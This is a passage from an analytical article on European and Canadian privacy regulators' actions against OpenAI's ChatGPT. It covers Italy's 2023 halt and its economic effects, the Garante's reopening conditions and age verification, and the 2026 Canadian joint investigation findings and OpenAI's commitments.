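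The answer about children is fairly strong. If a service cannot tell who is 12, the only immediate way to protect 12-year-olds is to stop it for everyone, so the halt was a blunt but sensible response to the lack of age checks. That reasoning does not cover the Garante's other complaints. Closing ChatGPT to Italian users stopped their new chats from reaching OpenAI and kept people in Italy from reading false statements about their neighbours, though people elsewhere still could. It did nothing about the web text already in the models, so it was a poor response to the training complaint, which raised the bigger legal question.

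No ruling settled this dispute. OpenAI asked the Garante to lift the halt and regained its Italian users before its 60 days to appeal ran out. The Tribunale di Roma mentioned the order in the background to its 2026 judgment but annulled only the later decision that imposed the fine.

### Effects on programmers, firms and analysts

The halt lasted four weeks, and economists quickly recognised it as a natural experiment. Italy had suddenly lost a tool that its neighbours kept, for reasons unrelated to how Italians worked. Using a method called difference-in-differences, researchers could compare the change in Italy with the change elsewhere over the same days and attribute the gap to the halt. The method works only if Italy and its neighbours would otherwise have followed the same trend.

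Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) published the first results on 20 April, before the halt had ended, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*. They used timestamped activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, from 1,786 users in Italy and 6,407 in Austria and France. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the halt began and then recovered.

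The figure describes a change that was small in absolute terms. It counts releases, which are finished versions of a program that a developer publishes for others to install. On a given day, only about 2.4% of users with a declared employer or other organisation published a release, and the halt reduced that share by 1.2 percentage points. The economists found no clear change in three broader measures of activity, or in releases among users with no declared organisation. The two-day dip may just reflect some developers publishing a few days late.

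Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reached a very different conclusion. They followed more than 36,000 GitHub users, added Spain to the comparison countries and compared activity from Monday to Thursday in the weeks before and after the halt began. They found no significant change in the share of Italian users who produced code on a given day, which was about 23%. Those users were slightly less likely to close an "issue" (a reported bug or requested change), which is more routine work.

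Less experienced programmers, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, became more productive without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The effect then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that the ChatGPT of early 2023 often wrote faulty code that beginners struggled to spot and fix, although they also consider that it may merely have been a distraction. The evidence for higher output is fairly weak, falling just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance on their main measure, but the evidence for better quality is stronger.

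Neither headline finding deserves much weight, because the same economists studied the same event and first found harm, then a benefit to beginners. In both versions, Italian programmers' overall activity hardly changed in the first week. Programmers also had substitutes, such as GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that uses OpenAI's technology. It kept working in Italy throughout because the Garante's order applied only to ChatGPT.

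The estimates for companies are much larger. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found in a working paper, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), that the shares of Italian firms more exposed to the technology did about 9% worse during the halt than those of less exposed firms. In *A cautionary tale* (2023), a summary from WashU Olin, the business school where he teaches, Bertomeu argued that generative AI is cheap to adopt and helps small businesses compete with much bigger ones that can afford more staff and equipment.

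Losing a four-month-old tool for four weeks can hardly cost a firm 9% of its value. Investors may have expected the halt to last much longer, or feared that Italy would restrict other AI products. Firms with high exposure to AI also differ from other firms in many ways, and any other news that affected them in April 2023 would affect the same figure. The result is better evidence of how investors reacted to the Garante than of what Italian companies lost.

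The economists' later, peer-reviewed article has a more convincing design. *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, compared financial analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same Italian firms. Using software that detects AI-written text, it found that the analysts in Italy relied less on AI during the halt. They also issued fewer earnings forecasts than the foreign analysts. News about a firm should affect both groups, so the gap between them is easier to attribute to the halt. The result suggests that some professionals in Italy had come to depend on ChatGPT within four months of its launch.

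These studies measured the losses caused by the halt, which seem to have been small for programmers and noticeable for analysts. They did not estimate what people gained from it in privacy or safety, so they cannot show that the losses outweighed the gains.

### How easily users evaded the geoblock

A geoblock checks where a connection appears to come from. A virtual private network (VPN) defeats it by passing the user's traffic through a computer in another country, and guides to doing this soon circulated online. Kreitmeir and Raschky used data from other EU countries to estimate how often Italians would have searched Google for VPNs without the halt. On Monday 3 April, the first working day, actual searches were 52 points higher than estimated on a 100-point scale, and over the week they were about 21 points higher on average. *Beyond Code* (2025), a later study of software developers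 that also used the halt, likewise shows searches surging during the halt and returning to earlier levels afterwards. Google reports searches on a relative scale, so the figures show that interest rose but not how many people got around the block.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked at Tor, a network that hides where its users are. The number of people in Italy who entered it through "bridges", its unlisted entry points, rose by about 9%, while ordinary use did not change. They interpreted the rise as people getting around OpenAI's block. That is doubtful, because a bridge hides Tor use from the user's internet provider but doesn't change what OpenAI can see, which is only the point where traffic leaves the network. The VPN searches are much better evidence that people evaded the block.

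Some Italians kept using ChatGPT through VPNs, so studies of the harm caused by the halt may underestimate it. Evasion also made the halt less effective, because people using VPNs were still in Italy and still sending OpenAI the data that the Garante had ordered it to stop using. Many employers forbid VPNs on their devices and networks, as Kreitmeir and Raschky point out, so the halt probably had more effect in offices than in homes, where a determined child could still use a VPN.

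## Setting conditions for the service's return

On 3 April 2023, the first working day after OpenAI had blocked Italian users, it emailed the Garante to offer a meeting. Eight days later the regulator's board adopted order no. 114, which set deadlines for nine measures, and agreed to suspend the halt once the company had carried out seven of them. OpenAI reopened ChatGPT to people in Italy on 28 April.

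### Eight days of talks

The board met OpenAI's top managers by video on 5 April. The company promised to be more open about how it handles personal data and checks ages, and to send the Garante a document setting out its plans, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI to address privacy concerns raised by Italian Data Protection Agency* (2023). It followed up with letters on 6 and 7 April. According to AGI's *ChatGPT, il Garante inizia l'esame delle proposte di OpenAi* (2023), the board held a special session on Saturday 8 April, the day before Easter, to begin examining OpenAI's proposals, and planned to resume on the Tuesday. (A board that could meet on a holiday weekend could probably also have met on 30 March, when its president signed the halt alone.)

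The resulting list of conditions was partly OpenAI's own work, though it is hard to tell how much. At a hearing in April 2024, the company recalled that the talks had led to a letter of commitments and then to the order. The board cited OpenAI's willingness to take concrete measures, but did not reproduce the letters. One condition seems to respond to the letters. On 6 April OpenAI had cited both legitimate interest and contract as its legal basis, in a passage the Garante later called confused, and the Garante ordered it to stop relying on contract for training. The demand for a campaign on national radio and television almost certainly came from the Garante, since OpenAI later pointed out that it had no marketing department.

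OpenAI had asked the Garante to lift the halt. Its board instead suspended the halt without revoking it and issued a second order under Article 58(2)(d) of the GDPR, which lets a regulator require a company to comply in a particular way by a particular date. The order gave OpenAI's promises legal force. If OpenAI broke them, it risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. The board also reserved the right to intervene again, urgently if necessary, if OpenAI carried out the measures badly.

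### The nine conditions

The table below compares the conditions in the order from the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali with what OpenAI did. The information on OpenAI's response to conditions 1 to 7 comes mainly from the Garante's statement of 28 April, which Paganini (2023) reproduced in *OpenAI reinstates ChatGPT service in Italy after meeting Garante Privacy’s demands*. The rest comes from the Garante's 2024 decision.

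| | What the Garante demanded | Deadline (2023) | What OpenAI did | Where it applied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A public notice telling users and non-users how it trains on their data and what rights they have | 30 April | Published a notice on training and a fuller privacy policy | Everywhere |
| 2 | A tool for users and non-users to object to training on data about them obtained from third parties | 30 April | Added an online objection form | Europe |
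| 3 | A tool to have false personal data corrected or, if that is technically impossible, erased | 30 April | Offered erasure, but not correction | Europe |
| 4 | A link to the notice that people can read before registering; existing users to see it when they return | 30 April | Put links on the home, login and sign-up pages; added a "welcome back" page | Links on the general site; "welcome back" page in Italy |
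| 5 | No more reliance on contract for training on users' data; consent or legitimate interest instead | 30 April | Chose legitimate interest | Europe, where the law requires a legal basis |
| 6 | If it chose legitimate interest, an easy way for users to object to training on their chats | 30 April | Added an opt-out form | Europe |
| 7 | An age gate that turns away minors on the basis of the age they state | 30 April | Asked new users for a date of birth and existing users to confirm their age | Italy |
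| 8 | A plan for age verification, then its introduction | 31 May for the plan; 30 September to start | Sent options on 31 May; announced a supplier on 29 September | Italy |
| 9 | An information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Ran newspaper notices, an interview and a web page without agreement | Italy |

### Why seven conditions had to come first

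In its press release of 12 April, the Garante said the reasons for urgency would no longer apply once OpenAI had met the April conditions. OpenAI could meet them all on its own website, mostly by writing pages and adding forms, and the board allowed 19 days. Age verification and a media campaign needed outside firms, so allowing more time for them was reasonable.

The timetable is harder to defend where children are concerned. The continuing risk to them had been the best reason for acting urgently in March, but the order let ChatGPT reopen with only an age gate and put off real age checks for up to five months. A ten-year-old can get past an age gate by typing a false date of birth. The Garante seems to have accepted this because the service would otherwise have stayed closed to adults while OpenAI looked for a supplier for the checks.

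### The choice between consent and legitimate interest

The condition on legal basis left OpenAI to choose between consent and legitimate interest as its justification for training. The board ruled out contract because, under the EDPB's guidelines on online services, a company can rely on it only for what it objectively needs to provide the service, and ChatGPT can answer a user's question without training on it afterwards. The board called leaving this choice to OpenAI a matter of *accountability*, the GDPR principle that a company must make its own legal assessment and be able to prove that it did.

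If OpenAI had chosen consent, it would have had to ask users before training on their chats, and could not have used the chats of anyone who didn't answer. Legitimate interest let it use everyone's chats except those of people who opted out. The company chose legitimate interest, which is unsurprising given this difference and the online opt-out form it had offered for chats since February. It kept contract as its legal basis for running the service itself.

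Leaving the choice of legal basis to OpenAI made it harder for the Garante to criticise the result. In January 2024 the regulator complained that OpenAI had never shown why it did not need consent. OpenAI replied that the order had not required this. The company had a point, though the Garante had said in April 2023 that it would keep its powers to check whichever basis OpenAI chose. The Garante never ruled on the choice, and it referred the question to Ireland's regulator after that became OpenAI's lead authority.

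The condition also covered only users' data, although the Garante had objected to the lack of a legal basis for training in general when it halted the service. For web text, the order required a notice and a way to object, but did not name a legal basis. Under the GDPR, a right to object normally applies to processing based on legitimate interest, so the Garante appears to have tolerated that basis for web text while its inquiry continued. This was a considerable concession, since web text made up nearly all of the pre-training data and getting consent for it was not realistic.

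### "At least" for people in Italy

The Garante required OpenAI to offer three of the tools "at least" to people connecting from Italy: one for objecting to training on data from third parties, one for correction or erasure, and one for opting out of training on chats. The Garante had no power to give rights to people in France or Germany, but with this wording it invited OpenAI to do so. OpenAI offered the objection and opt-out forms across Europe and published its notice on training for everyone. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) quoted the Garante's remark that some of the new information had also gone to users outside Europe.

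OpenAI probably offered the objection form across Europe more because of law and cost than because of the order's wording. The GDPR gave people the same right to object in every EU country, and 26 other national regulators could each have asked for the same form. Offering the form to all of Europe also costs little more than offering it to Italy. Age checks, however, turn some customers away and annoy others. The order required them only for people connecting from Italy, without the "at least" it used for the form, and OpenAI did not extend them further.

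### What the Garante accepted on 28 April

OpenAI wrote to the Garante on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, and restored access the same day. The order suspended the halt as soon as OpenAI complied, so the board did not need to vote again. The Garante therefore had little time to check OpenAI's account, unless they had settled the details beforehand. OpenAI's spokesperson told Reuters that the company had "addressed or clarified" the issues (Cyprus Mail, *ChatGPT is available again to users in Italy, spokesperson says*, 2023). The word "clarified" suggests that OpenAI did not accept all the Garante's complaints.

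OpenAI did less than the order required on at least one point. The age gate was supposed to turn away everyone who gave an age under 18, and the Garante's press release had described users declaring that they were adults. OpenAI's "welcome back" page instead let people continue if they confirmed that they were over 18, or over 13 with a parent's consent. New users had to enter a date of birth, which blocked anyone under 13, and those aged 13 to 17 had to confirm that a parent had agreed. The Garante listed these measures without objecting. Its own drafting was partly at fault, because the condition on age verification allowed teenagers with parental consent, as did OpenAI's terms of service. The temporary gate was meant to be stricter than the permanent system that would replace it, which made little sense.

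Chan (2023) also reported in *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands* that the company's announcement linked to new pages in English, and that a spokeswoman did not immediately say whether Italian versions existed. The order required a notice that met the GDPR's standards of clarity, and the Garante later counted an English-only privacy policy among OpenAI's violations as of March 2023. A notice in English would have been of limited use to many of the non-users it was meant to inform.

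The Garante welcomed OpenAI's progress but reminded it of the work still to do, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT is back in Italy* (2023). Japan's Cabinet Office compared the Garante's demands with OpenAI's response and marked age verification and the information campaign as outstanding.

### Erasure in place of correction

OpenAI told the Garante in April 2023 that it was technically impossible, for the time being, to correct false statements about people. The order allowed erasure instead, so the company met the condition as written. People could send requests by email or through the objection form while OpenAI continued to research how to make corrections.

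At the 2024 hearing, OpenAI explained that when it grants an erasure request, it stops ChatGPT from giving out the information and filters it out of the training data for later models. Erasure did not remove the person from the existing model. People can state their reasons on a form, and a dedicated team reviews the requests, which OpenAI balances against any competing rights. OpenAI also argued that training data should count as "dematerialised" once the company has broken it into tokens. That may be a fair description of how a model stores text, but it does little to help people about whom the model still produces false statements.

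Blocking is a reasonable remedy for some people. If ChatGPT wrongly describes a doctor as a convicted fraudster, the doctor mainly wants it to stop. But the doctor may also want patients who ask ChatGPT to get the right answer, which erasure cannot provide. Erasure also makes the chatbot less useful to everyone else, so OpenAI has a reason to develop proper corrections. By November 2023 the company had told the Garante that it corrected some errors, so either the technique had improved in seven months or "impossible" had been too strong.

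### The information campaign

People can use their right to object only if they know about it. In March 2023 ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy, and OpenAI could reach them through the chatbot. It had no such contact with everyone else whose information might be in the training text, potentially the whole Italian population. The order therefore required OpenAI to run a non-promotional campaign on all the main Italian media, telling people that it had probably collected their data for training, that a detailed notice was on its website, and that they could ask for erasure.

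On 15 May, the day of the deadline, OpenAI told the Garante that it had complied. That day, the business supplement of *La Repubblica*, a national daily, published an interview with Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. OpenAI had also bought space for educational material in the print editions of *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*, another daily, and put up a page for users on its website. It was preparing a video, which it hoped to finish with the Garante and release through the regulator's channels, but it had run nothing on radio or television.

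The Garante replied on 18 May that it strongly opposed the campaign because OpenAI had not agreed the content with it or told it in advance. It gave the company until the next day to submit a new plan, then extended the deadline to 23 May. OpenAI then offered to arrange messages on national television and radio explaining how it trained ChatGPT, that training involved personal data, and how people could exercise their rights. On 22 June the Garante answered that it had too little information to judge the likely effect of the company's social media plans. It considered the newspaper and television plans below expectations and unlikely to reach the intended public. It also refused to let OpenAI use its logo.

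OpenAI maintained that it had met the condition properly despite having little time and no communications office in Europe, or at most had misread the order. It said the order set out the main points clearly enough for it to proceed without an agreed text. This is unconvincing, because the order plainly required the two sides to agree on the content. Even with little time and experience, OpenAI could have emailed a draft to the regulator, which it had met by video within two days of asking.

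The Garante handled the dispute badly too. One day was too short a deadline for planning a national campaign, and the regulator then took 30 days to answer OpenAI's revised proposal. Its 2024 decision explains what it disliked about the plans but not what would have satisfied it. The decision records no further exchange on the campaign before the formal charges of January 2024, and does not mention any television or radio message being broadcast. The Garante attributed €5.68 million of the fine it imposed that year to OpenAI's failure over the campaign.

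When it set that amount, the Garante described the campaign, not quite accurately, as a condition for reopening the service in Italy. The April 2023 order had tied the reopening only to the first seven conditions, and OpenAI already had its Italian users back when the campaign was due.

### Age verification through Yoti

On 31 May OpenAI sent the Garante a set of options for age verification rather than a finished plan. It suggested checks by an outside company, Italy's public digital identity system (SPID), artificial intelligence, credit cards combined with another method, and ways of confirming parental consent, such as specific questions. It pointed out that European regulators had no common position on the subject. The Garante replied on 22 June that it was up to OpenAI to choose, by September, a method that met the condition.

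OpenAI announced its choice on 29 September, the day before the deadline. It had hired Yoti, a company that checks people's ages for other businesses. After a short trial it dropped one of the planned methods, an app that stored a user's verified identity, and added credit cards. By November 2023 the system had three methods:

- Yoti estimates the user's age from a selfie and deletes the photograph immediately. In September OpenAI had given the error of this method as 1.79 years.
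- Yoti scans a passport, driving licence or identity card and works out the user's age from the date of birth. It deletes the data when the session ends, or after 25 hours if the user does not finish.
- Yoti checks a credit card in the user's name by requesting authorisation for a temporary payment of £0.30.

Chiara (2025), in *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*, calls the age check a three-layered mechanism, but the methods were alternatives, and users on OpenAI's forum described choosing between them. Whichever method a user picked, Yoti sent OpenAI only the result and a session number, not the photographs or documents. This was a sensible answer to the obvious objection that a privacy regulator was making people hand over more personal data to use a chatbot.

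The system was much stronger than an age gate but still had gaps. An age estimate that is off by nearly two years cannot reliably separate 12-year-olds from 14-year-olds unless the operator sets the pass mark well above 13. A child could borrow a parent's credit card. None of the three methods checks for parental consent, although the order required OpenAI to keep out 13- to 17-year-olds who lacked it.

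Age verification also caused trouble for some users. In *ChatGPT Age verification issue*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, people complained that Yoti scanned their face or documents and then sent them back to the start without confirming anything. Users in another thread, *Account disabled*, had lost access to their accounts and could not find out how to verify their age until OpenAI's staff arranged a help page. These few complaints do not show how common the problems were.

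OpenAI introduced the age checks only in Italy, and its impact assessment for the system covered only users there. It later told the Garante that neither Italian law nor the GDPR requires age verification, and that it had complied voluntarily to go beyond normal market practice, although the Garante had ordered the checks. The company thus chose to meet an expensive demand it thought had no legal basis rather than contest it in court.

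The Italian requirement has outlasted the original system. OpenAI was still using Yoti in autumn 2025, according to NYU Stern's *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache*, but has since moved to Persona. In Italy, Persona may ask for both a live selfie and a government ID, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. Users there must complete the check within 60 days of a prompt or lose some features, according to PC Gamer's 2026 article *Following Discord's suit, OpenAI will also predict your age*. OpenAI's help page *My account was deactivated because I didn't verify my age in time* explains how people who missed the Italian deadline can get their accounts back.

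### Conditions before and after the reopening

OpenAI met the seven April conditions, or came close enough to satisfy the Garante, in 17 days, but then failed to meet the campaign condition due two weeks later. This suggests, but does not prove, that OpenAI cooperated while the halt was in force and stopped once it had its users back.

The halt can't be the only reason OpenAI complied, though it may explain why the company worked so quickly. OpenAI introduced age verification, the most intrusive of the nine measures and probably the most expensive, about five months after the service reopened. The April conditions were also much easier to meet, since most of them needed only new text and forms on a website.

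The way the Garante wrote the two later conditions probably mattered as well. For age verification, it set one date for a plan and another for the start, left the method to OpenAI, and could see for itself whether the checks existed. There was also an obvious threat of another halt, because the Garante had already closed the service partly over children's access and had reserved the right to act urgently again. The campaign had a single deadline and depended on the two sides agreeing. When they did not agree, the Garante could either halt the service again, which would have been far out of proportion to some poor newspaper notices, or impose a fine, which took until late 2024.

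A regulator in the same position would do better to settle anything that needs its approval before it lifts a halt. The Garante could have required an agreed text and list of media by 30 April, with the broadcasts to follow in May. OpenAI would then have had a strong reason to send a draft early, and the Garante would have had to state what it wanted while the company was still responsive. But a disagreement over wording could have kept ChatGPT closed to Italian users for longer, so this approach suits only a few conditions that the regulator can describe precisely.

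## Investigating and negotiating in Canada

Philippe Dufresne, Canada's federal privacy commissioner, announced an investigation of OpenAI on 4 April 2023, five days after Italy's halt order. He and three provincial authorities published their findings on 6 May 2026. ChatGPT remained available to Canadians throughout. Dufresne could not have halted it, because the federal commissioner cannot give companies orders.

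In May 2023 the federal privacy commissioner closed the single complaint that had started the case and opened a wider investigation on his own initiative, together with the privacy authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. The four could now examine how OpenAI had built and run ChatGPT, regardless of what had happened to the complainant. They worked jointly to pool their expertise and to spare OpenAI four separate inquiries, and they limited the investigation to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. By January 2024 ChatGPT had several million monthly users in Canada.

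### What each authority could order

Each authority applied its own law. The federal law is the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA). The three provinces' laws largely replace it for business within their borders.

Dufresne could not fine anyone either. If a company ignored his recommendations, he could ask the Federal Court to order changes, normally within a year of his report. The commissioners of British Columbia and Alberta can issue binding orders, but only a court can fine an organisation there, up to C$100,000 per offence. Quebec's Commission d'accès à l'information (the Quebec commission) has the strongest powers. It can issue orders and, since 22 September 2023, impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 2% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also prosecute, with fines of up to C$25 million or 4%.

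Formal powers do not guarantee quick results. The three provincial authorities ordered Clearview AI to stop collecting photographs of their residents in December 2021, and the litigation was still running in 2026. Dufresne's predecessor found in 2019 that Facebook had broken PIPEDA and took the company to court, but the Supreme Court of Canada did not hear the case until March 2026.

A court fight with OpenAI could have gone the same way. The company denied that Canadian law covered anything it did before ChatGPT's launch. It also argued that British Columbia's commissioner and the federal one could not both have authority over the same facts, and that the law did not cover answers people obtained for personal use. The authorities rejected all three arguments, but a court would have had to consider them afresh.

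### Evidence and bargaining

OpenAI's lawyers sent long written submissions. Investigators interviewed several OpenAI employees in San Francisco, online, and at the federal commissioner's office in Gatineau, Quebec. Between November 2023 and May 2024, they also tested ChatGPT in the federal laboratory, using it as ordinary users would. They opened accounts, noted how often the service warned them about errors, tried its data export tool, and tested how OpenAI distinguished public figures from private people.

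These tests could show only what a user sees, and OpenAI refused to open its systems, citing security, confidentiality and operational reasons. It reported that GPT-3.5 blocked private or sensitive information in 98% of cases and GPT-4 in 100%, but it did not corroborate the internal evaluation behind these figures. The authorities still made adverse findings against OpenAI. They accepted its admission that it handled personal information as sufficient evidence that it did, and inferred from its limited filtering that the training data must have included sensitive details.

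They then sent OpenAI a preliminary report with recommendations. The company replied on 2 September 2025 that it already complied in most respects and described measures it had recently introduced. Negotiations continued into the spring of 2026.

Both sides made concessions. The Quebec commission had provisionally found that OpenAI did not properly tell account holders it trained on their chats, but changed its mind after OpenAI pointed to an additional pop-up notice. People using ChatGPT in a browser without an account saw the notice only after sending their first message. On 24 March 2026, OpenAI told the commission that it would show them the notice before that message.

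In their joint report, the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta and its partners acknowledged that OpenAI's eventual commitments differed in many respects from their recommendations. On accuracy, the regulators had asked for source links whenever ChatGPT gave personal information, and for a marker on any fact without a source. OpenAI instead pointed to a web search feature that cites sources when it is active. Dufresne accepted such substitutes if he thought they served the purpose of the original recommendation.

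### What the authorities found

The four regulators accepted that building a chatbot was a legitimate purpose and that OpenAI's use of a small, partly filtered sample of chats was proportionate to it. They objected to how broadly OpenAI had collected text from the web. It had excluded few kinds of site, and had kept social media, discussion forums and sites aimed at children. It removed sites that compile details about individuals, such as checkpeople.com, only from GPT-4 onwards.

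OpenAI replied that it had no less intrusive way to build a capable model. It cited a Google experiment with differential privacy, a training technique that limits how much any one piece of text can affect the model, which had produced a model about as useful as an ordinary one from five years earlier. The authorities answered that OpenAI's new filter proved that less intrusive means "would have been available" for the older models. This is the weakest step in their reasoning. Building a filter during the inquiry does not show that OpenAI could have built one in 2021 at a similar cost, and a company that expects regulators to use its improvements against it has less reason to disclose them. The finding does not really depend on that step, though, because leaving out children's sites required no new technology.

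The federal, Alberta and British Columbia authorities started from the same rule on consent. A company generally needs *express consent*, a clear yes, if the information is sensitive, if people would not reasonably expect the use, or if the use creates a real risk of significant harm. Otherwise it may be able to infer consent from the circumstances, which PIPEDA calls *implied consent*. OpenAI relied on implied consent for web text, citing a 2025 Alberta judgment about Clearview in which the court said that people who post without privacy settings expect search engines to index what they write.

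The authorities rejected the comparison with search engines because search engines were familiar and sent people to existing pages, while ChatGPT was new and generated new text, some of it false. Someone who posted on a forum ten years earlier could not have expected to help train a product that did not exist, and many people are online only because somebody else wrote about them. This argument is convincing for models that OpenAI trained before the public had heard of ChatGPT.

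The same three authorities found that OpenAI also needed express consent to train on chats. By October 2023 only a negligible number of Canadian users had opted out, but that is weak evidence of what users wanted, because until April 2024 anyone who opted out through the account settings also lost their chat history. The authorities called this a deceptive design. A separate online form let users opt out without losing their history. For some time, people using ChatGPT without an account in a phone's browser could not find the setting at all, and OpenAI fixed this only on 4 November 2025.

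The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) sets out the remaining findings:

- **Openness.** OpenAI's privacy pages were readable but did not make clear that the training data could include posts from blogs, forums and social media.
- **Accuracy.** OpenAI had tested its models on subjects such as mathematics and history, but never on how accurately they described people. Its warnings about errors were not prominent, and users often had no sources to check.
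- **Access, correction and deletion.** The data export tool produced files that were hard to read and sometimes incomplete. OpenAI acted on requests about training data or false answers only when it could verify that the information concerned the person asking. Someone with a common name might learn only that the name appeared in the data.
- **Retention.** OpenAI launched ChatGPT without a final policy on how long it would keep personal information, and set no end date for keeping web text.
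- **Accountability.** It released the service before measuring its accuracy about people or settling how long to keep their data.

The Quebec commission made no finding on openness or accuracy, because its law treats them differently. British Columbia's accuracy finding was narrower than the others, covering only answers that someone used to make a decision about a person or passed to another organisation.

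The accountability finding has some support from OpenAI. One of its co-founders told *MIT Technology Review* in March 2023 that factual errors had been the company's biggest worry before launch, but that it went ahead because the models seemed somewhat better than others in "limited evaluations". So OpenAI did consider the problem, but it judged ChatGPT by whether it beat its competitors, a comparison that is of little use to someone ChatGPT describes falsely.

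### The training-data filter

The most important measure OpenAI described in its reply was a filter that masks names, phone numbers, email and home addresses, and social media handles in text before training, so that the model does not learn these personal details. The company first used it on chats, in place of a weaker tool from another supplier, and later on web text and licensed material.

The filter uses context to distinguish private people from public figures and fictional characters. It can mask a politician's home phone number and leave the office number. It does not try to remove everything personal. If a forum post names a neighbour and describes her illness, the filter should remove her name and leave the description, so that the model learns how people write about being ill without connecting the illness to her.

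OpenAI gave the authorities results from two tests of the filter. On a public set of about 300,000 artificial text samples, the filter found 98–99% of the personal details and wrongly flagged 3–6% of other text. OpenAI had first adjusted the filter using a small part of the same set. On 80,000 artificial chat excerpts labelled by professional annotators, the filter found 25% more personal identifiers than the old tool and cut false alarms by more than 96%.

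These are good results, but they come from OpenAI's own tests on artificial text, which is probably tidier than real forum posts. If a training set contained a billion names, numbers and addresses, missing 1–2% would still leave 10 to 20 million in place. Masking a name does not always hide a person, since a description such as "the only dentist in the village" can identify someone just as well.

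The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI's ChatGPT* says OpenAI "has implemented" the filter. Alberta's version of the summary, in the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report* (2026), introduces the measures with "OpenAI has indicated". Alberta's wording is more accurate because the authorities could not run the filter themselves.

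### Measures already taken and new promises

OpenAI described ten measures that it had taken during the inquiry, and then agreed to seven more. The table below keeps them apart.

| Subject | What OpenAI said it had already done | What it newly promised | Deadline (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Introduced the filter; retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025 | None | None |
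| Openness | None | A Canadian blog post, in English and French, on training, privacy and accuracy | 6 May |
| Openness | None | A fuller explanation of its training sources; a notice before the first message for people using ChatGPT in a browser without an account | 6 August |
| Accuracy | Added web search with sources; published accuracy assessments; introduced new factual tests for GPT-5 | A link to its article on ChatGPT's errors, in the blog post | 6 May |
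| Access | Improved its automatic reply to requests | Clearer data exports, with advice on how to challenge their contents | 6 November |
| Correction and deletion | Used web search to update answers; learned to block single details about public figures | A test of refusing to give the names or birth dates of public figures' children and other relatives who are minors | 6 November |
| Retention | Adopted formal retention schedules; set criteria for keeping training data | A report confirming that it does not use retired datasets to develop models | 6 November |
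| Reporting | None | Quarterly reports, with evidence, until it has met every promise | Continuing |

Every fixed deadline has now passed. OpenAI promised to send its quarterly reports to the four authorities but did not promise to publish them, so the public has to rely largely on the authorities to learn whether the company met its commitments. In *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada*, Dufresne (2026) promised to keep monitoring the company. His usual one-year limit for going to court ends in about May 2027, so he has time to act on the first few reports.

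Some of the promises are modest. OpenAI agreed only to test the protection for public figures' families. Its retention promise covers only datasets that it collects lawfully in future. None of the seven promises requires it to delete the web text it gathered for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though the authorities found that it had collected this text unlawfully and still held it. OpenAI's statement that it did not build its current models on these two retired ones does not address the text itself.

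### Why the outcomes differed

Dufresne declared the complaint "well-founded and conditionally resolved", meaning that OpenAI had broken the law but would resolve the problem if it carried out all its measures. His main reasons were that the filter and other safeguards would sharply reduce the personal information in training data, that OpenAI had retired the offending models, and that people now knew more about AI and so were more likely to expect companies to train on public text. OpenAI could therefore rely on implied consent for its current and future models. He also cited freedom of expression and a recent Supreme Court ruling that courts should interpret statutes in a way that keeps up with technology.

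The commissioners of Alberta and British Columbia had no such room. Their statutes do not mention implied consent, and instead set out when a company may treat a person as having consented. In broad terms, two routes could have applied:

1. The person voluntarily gives the information to the organisation for the purpose in question.
2. The organisation notifies the person, in terms they can understand, and allows a reasonable time to refuse. The person does not refuse, and the use is reasonable given how sensitive the information is.

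Someone who posts on a forum gives the information to the forum, not to OpenAI, and OpenAI had not notified the people whose information was in its training text. Neither route to consent depends on how well a company filters its data or how familiar people are with AI, so the measures that persuaded Dufresne could not help OpenAI here. The two commissioners found the complaint well-founded and unresolved because OpenAI "has not obtained, and cannot obtain," consent for the web text used to train its models.

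The regulators did not issue an order, however, and they declined to rule on later models. OpenAI could go on offering its chatbot in the two provinces where they found the company had broken the law. Their restraint is understandable, because an order that followed the finding to its conclusion would require OpenAI either to train without most of the web or to leave, and the same reasoning would apply to any competitor that trained on similar text. But it leaves the finding with little practical force for now.

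Quebec's commission considered purpose, individual rights and accountability conditionally resolved, but consent and retention unresolved. Quebec's law puts more weight on telling people what will happen to their information, and OpenAI had no records showing that anyone had told the people whose information appeared in its web text, or had obtained their consent where the law required it. The company argued that its training fell under an exception for journalistic material. The commission accepted that the exception might cover news that OpenAI licensed from publishers, but not everything on the web, and found that predicting likely words involves no editorial judgement.

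The commission's most demanding recommendation concerns the setting that let ChatGPT train on users' chats unless they switched it off. Since 22 September 2023, section 9.1 of Quebec's law has required companies that offer a service with privacy settings to make the most protective one the default. OpenAI argued that the rule covered only disclosing information to outsiders, not using it inside the company. The commission pointed out that the minister behind the law had described such settings as "primarily" about sharing data, which implies that they cover other things too.

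The commission recommended that OpenAI leave training off until a user turns it on. Very few Canadians had opted out when training was the default, and probably few would opt in, so OpenAI could lose most of its training chats from Quebec. OpenAI did not include this change among its seven commitments. The commission reserved the right to issue orders, and a penalty would probably be easiest to justify on this issue, because its power to impose penalties took effect on the same day as section 9.1.

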